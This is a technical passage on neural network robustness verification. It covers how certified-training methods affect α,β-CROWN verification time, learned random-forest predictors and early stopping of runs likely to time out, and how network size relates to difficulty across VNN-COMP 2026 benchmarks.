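*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares these methods on several convolutional networks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's mean time per instance in seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255 and a limit of 300 seconds. The number in each network's name is its layer count. The wide CNN7 has four times as many filters per convolutional layer as the narrow one.

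| Training method | CNN5 | CNN9 | Narrow CNN7 | Wide CNN7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| SABR | 10.6 | 18.9 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 9.3 | 13.6 | 16.6 | 14.0 |

Increasing the depth from five layers to nine lengthened the mean verification time by 26% to 85%. Quadrupling the number of filters lengthened it by 53% to 88% for three of the training methods but shortened it by 16% for MTL-IBP. The training method mattered more than depth or width. On every architecture, networks trained with the method that led to the slowest verification took 4.6 to 6.7 times as long to verify as those trained with the method that led to the fastest.

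These comparisons are not fully controlled. Each figure is an average over a group of networks, often around ten, with different trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Each architecture and method was also tuned separately, so learning rates and many other settings vary along with depth and width.

A short verification time also doesn't mean a network is better. On the standard CNN7, the highest certified accuracy was 56.0% with IBP and 64.6% with MTL-IBP. The IBP networks were quicker to verify partly because they had fewer robust predictions to prove.

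The advantage of IBP disappeared at a larger radius. With a limit of 1,000 seconds on the standard CNN7, mean verification times at ε = 2/255 ranged from 7 seconds for IBP to 52 for SABR. At 8/255 they ranged from 9 seconds for CROWN-IBP to 16 for SABR, and IBP took 14. Most of these networks were faster to verify at the larger radius. A larger ε makes a fixed network harder to prove robust, but these networks were trained separately for each radius.

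### One architecture, three kinds of training

The CORA benchmark in the 2026 competition looks ideal for testing the effect of training on verification time. Ladner and colleagues describe a single architecture with seven layers of 250 neurons, the same size as the example network used above to count multiplications. The networks cover three image datasets and three training methods (ordinary, IBP and set-based).

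*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduces a training method that encloses all the outputs a region of inputs can produce. It computes a gradient for every point in that enclosure, whereas ordinary training computes one per image. Each gradient shows how the output should change. Gradients that point towards the centre shrink the enclosure, so a fast incomplete verifier is more likely to prove the property.

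The architecture requires the same number of multiplications for every network in the benchmark, except in the first layer, whose size depends on the images. Any large difference in verification time between the training methods would therefore have to come from the weights.

The competition report gives totals for the benchmark's 180 instances but does not divide them by training method. α,β-CROWN solved 152, with 127 refutations and 25 proofs. Most of the solved instances therefore show how easily a verifier finds counterexamples, and provide little evidence on whether IBP or set-based training makes proofs faster. The organisers publish each tool's result files, so a reader could still compare the training methods by matching each instance to its network.

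### Wider networks, with and without more timeouts

The best large-scale evidence on width comes from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the same competition. It has six networks trained with MTL-IBP, in three pairs of a standard CNN-7 and a wider version. α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. The refuted share in the table is calculated by subtracting proofs and timeouts from the correctly classified images.

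| Dataset and ε | Network | Correctly classified | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
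| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

Widening more than doubled the timeouts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and raised them by 70% on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 it made no difference.

Slower subproblems could explain part of the increase. The wide CNN7 of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos has twice as many filters per layer as the standard one, which doubles the number of ReLUs in the convolutional layers and quadruples the multiplications in most of them. They also had to halve the batch size to fit the wide network into GPU memory. But slower subproblems can't explain all of the increase, because the extra computation is just as large at 8/255, where timeouts did not rise.

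The weight w is a more promising explanation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list MTL-IBP settings with w at 0.001 or 0.002 for 2/255 and 1/255, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for 8/255. When training weights interval bounds that heavily, one fast pass may settle nearly everything the verifier can prove, so extra width has little search to prolong. Many more proofs depend on branch and bound when w is tiny.

Their data support this. They ranked their MTL-IBP networks by the share of images that CROWN proved without any splitting, then by the share that the complete verifier proved. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 over 12 networks at 8/255, but only 0.33 over 10 networks at 2/255, where the search changed the order considerably.

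This remains a conjecture, because the listed settings do not belong to the six competition networks, and the competition report omits the values of w for those six. The accuracies also suggest that width was not the only difference. At 2/255, the wide network classified 1.8 percentage points more images correctly, but the verifier proved 5.8 points fewer. Training with less emphasis on certification would also have this effect. Running a bounding pass on each of the six networks and counting the unstable neurons would help to separate these explanations.

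The timeouts at 2/255 also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. The true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

The benchmark contains only 60 instances, ten per network, deliberately selected to favour hard ones. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the selection, compared with 5% of the original 60,000 runs. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 33. Those rates are useful for comparing verifiers, but they are far too pessimistic to use as a forecast for an ordinary test set.

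### What the architecture reveals before training

A user can read a network's depth and width from its architecture, but not how it was trained, and neither depth nor width reliably predicts how many instances will time out. Larger networks usually took longer to verify in these comparisons, but the evidence does not support a fixed multiplier per layer or per filter.

Users cannot tell the training method from the architecture, but they often know it already, and recording it takes no computing time. A forecast made before any bounding pass should therefore include the layer sizes, the training method, the radius used in training and the weight on the certified loss.

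A forecast would still need a bounding pass even with a full training record. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examined six differently trained networks for each of two image datasets, using 100 images per network. The share of neurons that stayed stable across several related input regions varied considerably between training methods, layers and datasets. The number of unstable neurons in one trained network may therefore be a poor predictor of the number in another network of the same shape.

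## Learned predictors of running time and timeouts

None of the measurements described so far reliably predicts verification time on its own. A statistical model can combine several of them, but it needs enough earlier runs of the verifier on similar instances to learn from. Researchers developed this method for older hard problems and later applied it to neural network verification, where it has predicted whether a run will time out much better than how long it will take.

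### How the method works on older problems

In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Frank Hutter and colleagues tested the method on 11 solvers and 35 sets of satisfiability problems, travelling salesperson problems and mixed integer programs. A mixed integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier turns each verification instance into a MIP.

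Researchers first run a solver in full on a collection of instances and record each running time. They also compute a list of numbers, called features, that describes each instance. They then fit a model on nine tenths of the instances to predict running time from the features, and test it on the remaining tenth. Doing this ten times, with a different tenth held out each time, gives a test prediction for every instance.

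Hutter and colleagues used 138 features for satisfiability problems and 121 for MIPs. Some take almost no time to compute, such as the number of variables. Others come from running a solver for a few seconds and recording how far it gets.

The best model overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many regression trees. A regression tree sorts the training instances into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first lower bound is below −2. The training algorithm chooses each question to make the running times within the resulting groups as similar as possible, and stops when the groups are small. The prediction for a new instance is the average time in the group where it ends up. A single tree can change a lot when a few training instances change. The forest reduces this problem by limiting each question to a random selection of features, so that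 the trees differ and their errors partly cancel. Because every prediction is an average of training times, a forest cannot predict a time longer than the longest in its training data.

Hutter and colleagues predict the logarithm of the running time instead of the time itself. Suppose two runs take 1 and 100 seconds and the model predicts 2 and 50. In seconds, the second error is 50 times as large as the first, so fitting a model to seconds would mainly reduce the errors on long runs. In base-10 logarithms, both errors are 0.30 because each prediction is wrong by a factor of two.

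The usual summary of these errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. In the example it is 0.25, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.8 (10^0.25). R² compares the squared errors with those of a model that always predicts the average. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they do only as well as that model, and negative if they do worse. In the example it is 0.91. The rank correlation is 1 because the predictions are in the right order.

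The running times of MiniSat, a satisfiability solver, varied by almost six orders of magnitude on a mix of competition problems. A random forest predicted the base-10 logarithm of these times with a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.47, so its predictions were typically off by a factor of three. The method did worse for the commercial solver Gurobi on a varied set of mixed integer programs, where the RMSE was 1.17, a factor of 15.

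Features that took longer to compute usually gave better predictions, but with diminishing returns. On a set of hardware-verification problems, MiniSat took 834 seconds on average. With only the numbers of variables and clauses as features, the RMSE in log10 running time was 1.1, a factor of 13. Features that took an average of 11 seconds to compute cut this to 0.25, a factor of 1.8. The full feature set took 136 seconds and reduced it only to 0.19.

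A model that predicts the logarithm of running time well can still badly underestimate the total running time of many instances. If two instances with the same features take 1 and 100 seconds, their average base-10 logarithm is 1, so the model predicts 10 seconds for each. The predicted total is 20 seconds, but the true total is 101. If the errors in the base-10 logarithm are normally distributed with an RMSE of 0.47, the sum of the predictions is too low by a factor of about 1.8.

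One of the features for satisfiability problems estimates the size of the search, using a method from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In a search that splits every open subproblem in two, the method follows a random path down the tree until the branch closes. If the branch closes at depth d, the estimate is 2ᵈ closed branches. A path reaches any particular branch at depth d with probability 1/2ᵈ, so the estimate is correct on average. For a tree with one branch that closes at depth 1 and two at depth 2, half the paths give an estimate of 2 and half give 4, for an average of 3. However, a few deep branches can account for most of a large tree, and random paths rarely reach them. Hutter and colleagues found the estimate very useful for some satisfiability solvers.

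### Ten thousand images and one network

Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, applied the method to the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The main experiment used only SDP-MLP-A, the 500-neuron network that had taken Tjeng and colleagues longest to verify, and covered all 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. With a limit of 9,600 seconds per image and Gurobi's default settings, the verifier proved 6,505 images robust, found counterexamples for 837 and timed out on 2,658.

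Kareem used two tools to extract features from each MIP. One computed the 121 MIP features of Hutter and colleagues. The other used SCIP, an open-source solver, to produce 1,966 features, including statistics from a partial solve that stops before any branching. Removing features that had the same value for every image or duplicated another feature left 81 from the first tool and 363 from the second.

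A random forest predicted running times with an RMSE of 0.686 from the SCIP features and 0.92 from the other set. The thesis does not state the unit, but it compares these errors directly with those of Hutter and colleagues, which implies base-10 logarithms. If so, typical predictions were wrong by factors of about five and eight, respectively. With the SCIP features, the model predicted running times for one group of images fairly accurately, but only when it could use the statistics from the partial solve.

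Kareem wanted these features mainly to choose the fastest of four Gurobi settings for each image. AutoFolio, a tool that learns to make such choices, did slightly worse in every variant than using the best single setting for all images. The score was the average time per image, with each timeout counted as ten times the limit. On the full set of images, the best single setting scored 16,483 seconds and AutoFolio scored between 16,503 and 16,610.

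Even a perfect choice would have scored 14,831, an improvement of only 10%. Most of that improvement would have come from about 154 images that the best single setting left unsolved and another setting solved. To check the tool, Kareem gave AutoFolio the true running times as features, and its choices were then nearly perfect. The tool therefore worked, but the MIP features contained too little information to tell the settings apart.

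The features predicted the answer much better than the running time. With timeouts excluded, a random forest using the SCIP features predicted with 98% accuracy whether the MIP was satisfiable, meaning that a counterexample existed. Always answering "robust" would have been right for 89% of the remaining images, so the model cut the error rate from 11% to under 2%. With the other feature set, accuracy was about 91%, barely better than always answering "robust". On a second network, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, a separately trained model reached about 95%, compared with 70% for always giving the more common answer.

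Some of the 98% probably reflects answers SCIP had already found. Any solution to one of these MIPs is a counterexample, and the number of solutions found so far was among the ten most useful features. The test set also included images that the network misclassifies without perturbation. At the 4.2% error rate Tjeng and colleagues measured, these images would make up about half of the 837 counterexamples, and they are the easiest to recognise.

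Nobody can exclude timeouts before running the verifier. When Kareem kept them as a third possible outcome, accuracy fell to 85%. A model that predicted only whether a run would time out was right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting that it would finish. Kareem suggests that confident predictions could give a quick estimate of a network's robustness, but warns that a verifier accepting them as answers might be unsound.

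### What Kaulen and colleagues measured

Kaulen and colleagues used features of the verifier's own search rather than those of a MIP. They ran three branch-and-bound verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN could handle all eleven benchmarks, while VeriNet could handle ten and Oval six because they did not support some of the architectures, which gave 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark. All eleven benchmarks are image classifiers. For five of them, the instances came from the first 1,000 test images. For each of the other six, they generated 500 instances by the competitions' rules.

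The table lists their static and dynamic features.

| Feature | Kind | Limited to |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction margin | Static | |
| Attack margin | Static | |
| First lower and upper bounds on y | Static | |
| Bounds after further optimisation | Static | α,β-CROWN and Oval |
| Share of output constraints proved at the start | Static | VeriNet |
| Number of unstable neurons | Static | |
| Subproblems bounded so far | Dynamic | |
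| All subproblems created so far, including those still waiting | Dynamic | |
| Fraction of subproblems proved | Dynamic | |
| Current lower and upper bounds on y | Dynamic | |
| Depth of the search tree | Dynamic | |
| GPU batches completed | Dynamic | α,β-CROWN and Oval |
| Time taken by the latest batch | Dynamic | |

If a batch was still running when Kaulen and colleagues collected the features, they also recorded the time already spent on it.

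### Predicting the time after ten seconds

In one experiment, Kaulen and colleagues used a random forest of 200 trees to predict each run's total running time after its first ten seconds. They trained the forest on four fifths of a benchmark's instances, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every instance had been in a test set. The results exclude instances that the verifier solved within the first ten seconds.

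| Benchmark | RMSE, α,β-CROWN | Rank correlation, α,β-CROWN | R², α,β-CROWN | R², VeriNet | R², Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 8×100 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Conv Big | 0.63 | −0.37 | −8.10 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Conv Small | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ResNet 2B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.56 | – |
| Marabou | 0.18 | 0.59 | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
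| Oval21 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| ViT | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.59 | – | – |
| SRI ResNet A | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.66 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 | – |

The best results are for α,β-CROWN on 5×100 and 8×100, the two fully connected digit classifiers. After ten seconds on these networks, α,β-CROWN was still running its integer-programming solver and had not started its own branch and bound, so the forest must have relied mostly on static features. These results are the best evidence here that one bounding pass and an attack can predict running time, at least for new images on a network the forest was trained on.

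The worst R², −8.10, is weak evidence about the method. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN left 11 instances unsolved and solved only one after the first ten seconds. The R² was therefore calculated from about a dozen runs divided among five tests, some of which contained only timeouts.

The results on the Marabou benchmark (not the verifier of the same name) show why RMSE should be read alongside R². The forest's RMSE of 0.18 means a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but always predicting the average time, which was close to 600 seconds, would have been more accurate. On this benchmark, the verifiers solved nearly everything they could within ten seconds, and almost all the remaining runs timed out. Times between 10 and 600 seconds span less than two orders of magnitude, and this narrow range lowers all the RMSE values, so they are not comparable with the 0.47 for MiniSat.

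Kaulen and colleagues call the results promising but conclude that they "did not generalise well enough for meaningful application". König (2025) includes the same study in the thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* and also finds that running times remain difficult to predict precisely. König would like to predict how long an instance would take beyond the cutoff. A forest trained only on runs capped at 600 seconds never predicts more than 600 seconds, so longer predictions would first require running verifiers with much larger time limits to find out whether and when they solve the hard instances.

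### Stopping runs that will time out

Deciding whether to stop a run requires only a yes-or-no prediction. Kaulen and colleagues run the verifier on the training instances for up to 600 seconds. They record the features every ten seconds and note whether the verifier eventually solved the instance. They then train a separate random forest for each ten-second checkpoint. Runs that finished before a checkpoint stay in its training data with their final features. Training one forest takes about 0.16 seconds.

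For a new instance, the procedure is:

1. Run the verifier for ten seconds and compute the features.
2. If the instance is still unsolved, use the forest for this checkpoint to compute a score between 0 and 1 for a timeout.
3. If the score is above a threshold θ, stop and record the result as unknown. Otherwise continue for another ten seconds and check again, until the verifier solves the instance or reaches the cutoff.

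The score is essentially the share of the 200 trees that predict a timeout, so a threshold of 0.99 requires at least 199 trees to predict one.

Suppose 150 trees predict a timeout after 10 seconds, 190 after 40 seconds and 199 after 120 seconds. With a threshold of θ = 0.5, the run stops at 10 seconds and saves 590 seconds. With θ = 0.9, it stops at 40 seconds and saves 560, and with θ = 0.99, it stops at 120 seconds and saves 480. If the verifier would have found a proof at 90 seconds, only the run with θ = 0.99 finds it. A mistaken stop produces an unnecessary "unknown", never a false proof or counterexample.

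With θ = 0.99, the method identified 84% of the timeouts. It also stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, not counting those that finished in the first ten seconds. It saved 64% of the running time on average. (König gives 85% for the timeouts and the same figures for the other two.)

These averages give each of the 27 combinations equal weight, whether it took one GPU hour or ninety. Early stopping reduced the total running time by 77%, from 1,072 GPU hours to 242. It reduced the number of solved instances by only 0.3%, from 13,348 to 13,307, because the verifiers solved most of these instances before the first checkpoint.

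### Choosing the threshold

Kaulen and colleagues also report results for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives each verifier's totals across the benchmarks. "Lost" instances are those the verifier would have solved if it had kept running.

| Threshold | α,β-CROWN, GPU hours | Lost | VeriNet, GPU hours | Lost | Oval, GPU hours | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 0 | 433.7 | 0 | 312.7 | 0 |
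| 0.99 | 71.4 | 17 | 131.8 | 18 | 38.9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 41 | 55.0 | 58 | 21.4 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 160 | 21.3 | 256 | 10.1 | 90 |

GPU time per additional solved instance is a useful measure for comparing thresholds. Across all three verifiers, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 takes another 59 GPU hours and recovers 386 instances, or about nine minutes each. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 recovers 79 more at about an hour and a half each. Running everything to the cutoff recovers the last 41 at about 20 hours each.

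For a rough comparison of several networks, a threshold of 0.9 looks like a good choice. A threshold of 0.5 can distort the comparison because it loses far more instances on some benchmarks than on others. VeriNet lost 16% of its solved instances on CIFAR-100 but less than 2% on ResNet 2B. A user who needs the highest certified accuracy the verifier can establish may still want to run every instance to the cutoff.

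The score measures agreement among trees that all learned from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. A threshold of 0.99 therefore does not mean that 99% of the stopped runs would have timed out. Finding the actual error rate requires applying the threshold to runs outside the training data and counting the mistakes.

### Where early stopping failed

The weakest results came from benchmarks where either solved instances or timeouts were rare. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 instances, which left only one timeout to learn from. Early stopping saved a quarter of an hour in total but cut off ten instances that the verifier would have solved. The reported 100% detection rate is based on that single timeout. Oval had 22 timeouts on the same benchmark, but the method caught only 9% of them and saved no time.

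The Marabou benchmark had the opposite problem, with many timeouts and very few slow successes. Each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds. Early stopping reduced VeriNet's running time by 88%. It wrongly stopped 53% of the instances that VeriNet would have solved after ten seconds, but this was only eight instances out of 176. A plain ten-second cutoff would have lost at most 15 instances and saved even more time, so the learned model added little on a benchmark like this.

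On Conv Big, the method identified only 43% of α,β-CROWN's timeouts. This mattered little because the whole benchmark took 1.5 GPU hours.

The savings also exclude the time needed to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on runs they had already recorded, and trained each model on four fifths of a benchmark's instances. Suppose a user has 1,000 images to verify and runs 800 of them in full to train the model. If early stopping then saves 64% of the running time on the other 200, and the images in both groups take equally long on average, the overall saving is only 13%. With the same 800 training runs and 10,000 images, it is 59%. Early stopping is therefore most useful for large campaigns on one network, or repeated ones with new inputs.

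König also suggests running several verifiers in parallel on the same instance and using early stopping to end the runs that look unlikely to succeed. On the benchmarks in this study, however, the verifiers' strengths did not differ enough to make this worthwhile.

### Why the number of unstable neurons mattered little

To find out which features the forests relied on, Kaulen and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features according to their contributions. They also repeated the experiments with one feature removed at a time to see whether the results got worse.

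For α,β-CROWN, the most important features overall were the total number of subproblems, the number already bounded and the current lower bound. Without them, the method took considerably longer. The first bounds and the attack margin mattered mainly at early checkpoints, before the search had got far. They were crucial on 5×100 and 8×100 during the integer-programming phase, where removing the attack margin increased the running time and reduced the number of instances solved.

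Feature importance differed somewhat for the other verifiers. The fraction of subproblems proved and the prediction margin mattered more for VeriNet than for α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that VeriNet's relatively weak attack gives a poor upper limit on y, which makes the simpler margin more informative. For Oval, the number of batches and the time per batch mattered a great deal, probably because later batches took much longer than early ones.

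The number of unstable neurons had little influence for α,β-CROWN and VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because the number limits the depth of the complete search tree, but 600 seconds is far too short to build that tree. At 200 subproblems per second, roughly the speed that Zhou and colleagues' data imply for photograph classifiers, a verifier handles 120,000 subproblems before the cutoff, enough for a full search with 15 unstable neurons. With either 100 or 500 unstable neurons, the verifier can finish in time only if branches close early, and the current lower bound is a better predictor of whether they will.

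The study's design may also partly explain the finding. Each model covered a single network, usually with the same ε for every image, so the number of unstable neurons probably varied less than it does between networks. That number did correlate with running time in the data of Tjeng and colleagues, where the rows were averages for different networks and radii. Removing one feature at a time also understates the importance of any feature that overlaps with others. Unstable neurons loosen the first lower bound, so a model that includes the bound already has part of the same information. The finding is therefore compatible with the ReluSplitter experiments, in which extra unstable neurons made verification slower.

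### Moving a model to a new network

Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each combination of verifier and benchmark, and tested each set on other instances from the same benchmark, so the network, verifier, cutoff and machine were the same in training and testing. The results show that the models work for new images on a network used in training. They provide no evidence about a new network, the case that matters most to someone planning a first campaign.

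The work on older problems is only partly reassuring. The forest for MiniSat covered a very mixed collection of problems, so a single model can handle considerable variety. But Hutter and colleagues drew the training and test instances from the same collection and did not hold out whole types of problem in that experiment.

A predictor trained on one network will probably be less reliable on another network or on different hardware. Raw bounds are comparable only within one network, so a random forest that predicts a timeout whenever the lower bound is still below −2 after 60 seconds could stop the wrong runs on a network with larger scores. Kaulen and colleagues rescale each feature by its mean and spread in the training data, but this does not correct for the new network's larger scores because the mean and spread come from the old network. Other features depend on the hardware. A faster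 GPU completes more batches in the first minute, so the same number of batches no longer indicates the same progress.

Recordings of 600-second runs are enough to train a model for a 300-second cutoff, because they show which instances the verifier had solved by then. Training a model for a cutoff longer than 600 seconds requires longer runs.

A direct test of transfer would train a model on ten of the α,β-CROWN benchmarks, apply it to the eleventh, and repeat this for each benchmark in turn. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on the held-out benchmark itself would show how much accuracy is lost in transfer. A limited search found no such study for neural network verifiers. Until there is one, the safe course is to train on full runs from the network in question.

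The constructed instances of Troxell and colleagues would make a demanding addition to such a test, because they break the usual link between a network's size and its difficulty. One family starts with a front section that computes

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input x, where a and b are constants and the region lies entirely between them. Both neurons are off throughout the region, so the output is always t. The rest of the network receives a single fixed point and can be as deep and wide as the designer likes without changing the answer. In exact arithmetic, one interval pass settles the property, and a model that had learned to associate size with timeouts would get it wrong.

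Another family pairs up neurons so that each one is unstable, but at least one in every pair is on for any input. The property is true, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately doesn't account for the connection between them. If a predictor is trained only on ordinary image classifiers, its training data may contain neither pattern.

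## What the verification competitions show about network size and difficulty

A learned predictor needs earlier runs on the same network. Somebody planning a first campaign has none, but they know the network's size, architecture and number of inputs. The best public data for testing whether these help with forecasting come from VNN-COMP, where many tools attempt the same instances on machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report results for 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, with 3,373 instances and networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%.

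Across these benchmarks, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of the share of instances solved, and the number of inputs is a somewhat better one. Neither result applies directly to an ordinary verification project, because the benchmarks' proposers chose the instances, perturbation sizes and time limits for the competition.

### Rules, machines and points

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 photographs for two classifiers. Its proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed this cap, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The average limit per instance ranges from 20 seconds on SafeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, to 1,200 seconds on VGGNet16, a large photograph classifier.

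The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three equally priced types. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the type whose GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It gets no points for a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown", and no bonus for speed. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool reached on it and multiply by 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

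The share of instances solved is more useful for forecasting than the score, and the two can differ a lot. On SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones, for 530 points. Vibecheck therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that violates the property, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. They have no similar check for proofs. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

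### A rank correlation across 22 benchmarks

The table below compares network size with the number of instances α,β-CROWN solved. It leaves out the Challenging Certified Training benchmark because the competition's overview of networks omits it, and the YOLO object detection benchmark because its entry in the overview contradicts the detailed description, which gives images of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 inputs.

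Many benchmarks contain several networks, so the size and input ranks use the largest value in each range. Rank 1 is the smallest. In the last column, a higher rank number means a larger share left unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved 13 of these benchmarks completely, so they tie, and each gets rank 7, the average of ranks 1 to 13.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Size rank | Input rank | Unsolved rank |
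|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Drone controller, fully connected | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 1 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers, fully connected | 1k–4k | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| SafeNLP | Sentence classifiers, fully connected | 4k | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft advisories, fully connected | 13k | 5 | 186 of 186 | 4 | 3.5 | 7 |
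| SAT ReLU | Encoded logic problems, fully connected | 100–35k | 2–100 | 100 of 100 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| ViT | Photograph classifiers, transformer | 68k–76k | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 6 | 14.5 | 22 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing, mixed layers | 203k | 4 | 60 of 60 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Collins RUL | Wear of aircraft parts, convolutional | 60k–262k | 400–800 | 62 of 62 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| ReluSplitter | Destabilised networks, mixed | 13k–625k | 5–3k | 120 of 120 | 9 | 14.5 | 7 |
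| ML4ACOPF | Power grids, mixed | 4k–680k | 22–402 | 68 of 69 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Dist Shift | Distorted digits, fully connected | 342k–855k | 792 | 72 of 72 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| CORA | Image classifiers, fully connected | 575k–1.1M | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 | 12 | 14.5 | 19 |
| MalBeWare | Malware classifiers, mixed | 102k–1.5M | 4k | 150 of 150 | 13 | 17 | 7 |
| SoundnessBench | Synthetic tests, mixed | 1.7M | 12k | 59 of 60 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 16 |
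| Traffic signs | Image classifiers, binary weights | 905k–1.7M | 2.7k–12k | 36 of 45 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Photograph classifier, residual | 3.6M | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photograph classifiers, residual | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 17 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| MetaRoom | Indoor objects, convolutional | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| NN4Sys | Database and video systems, mixed | 33k–37M | 1–308 | 194 of 194 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
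| TLL | Two-level lattices, fully connected | 17k–67M | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| cGAN | Image generators, mixed | 500k–68M | 5 | 20 of 21 | 21 | 3.5 | 17 |
| VGGNet16 | Photograph classifier, convolutional | 138M | 150k | 18 of 18 | 22 | 22 | 7 |

With 22 benchmarks, the average rank is 11.5. To correlate size with the unsolved share, take each benchmark's distance from 11.5 on both rankings and multiply the two. For ViT this gives (6 − 11.5) × (22 − 11.5) = −57.75, and for TinyImageNet (16 − 11.5) × (18 − 11.5) = 29.25. The 22 products add up to 243.25. The squared distances add up to 884.5 for size and 703 for the unsolved share, so the rank correlation is

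243.25 / √(884.5 × 703) = 0.31.

The same calculation for inputs gives

360 / √(879 × 703) = 0.46.

If the ranks were in random order, a correlation of 0.31 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about one time in six, and one of 0.46 or stronger about one time in 30. The two missing benchmarks would probably strengthen the correlation with inputs, since both use images and α,β-CROWN finished neither.

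Using the largest network in each benchmark is arbitrary, and the 13-way tie hides differences in difficulty. On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved eight. The next table repeats the calculation with the smallest value in each range and with PyRAT's results.

| Correlation with the unsolved share | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, largest network | 0.31 | 0.04 |
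| Parameters, smallest network | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Inputs, largest value | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Inputs, smallest value | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The correlation with parameter count ranges from zero to moderate, depending on these choices. The correlation with the number of inputs varies less. Having few inputs plausibly makes verification easier because the verifier can split the input region. But the benchmarks with few inputs are mostly controllers and estimators, while those with thousands are mostly image classifiers, so the type of network could also explain the correlation, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

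The type of task may predict difficulty better than network size does. Of the 209 instances α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 199 come from six image-classifier benchmarks: ViT (77), CIFAR-100 (40), CORA (28), TinyImageNet (23), Challenging Certified Training (22) and traffic signs (9).

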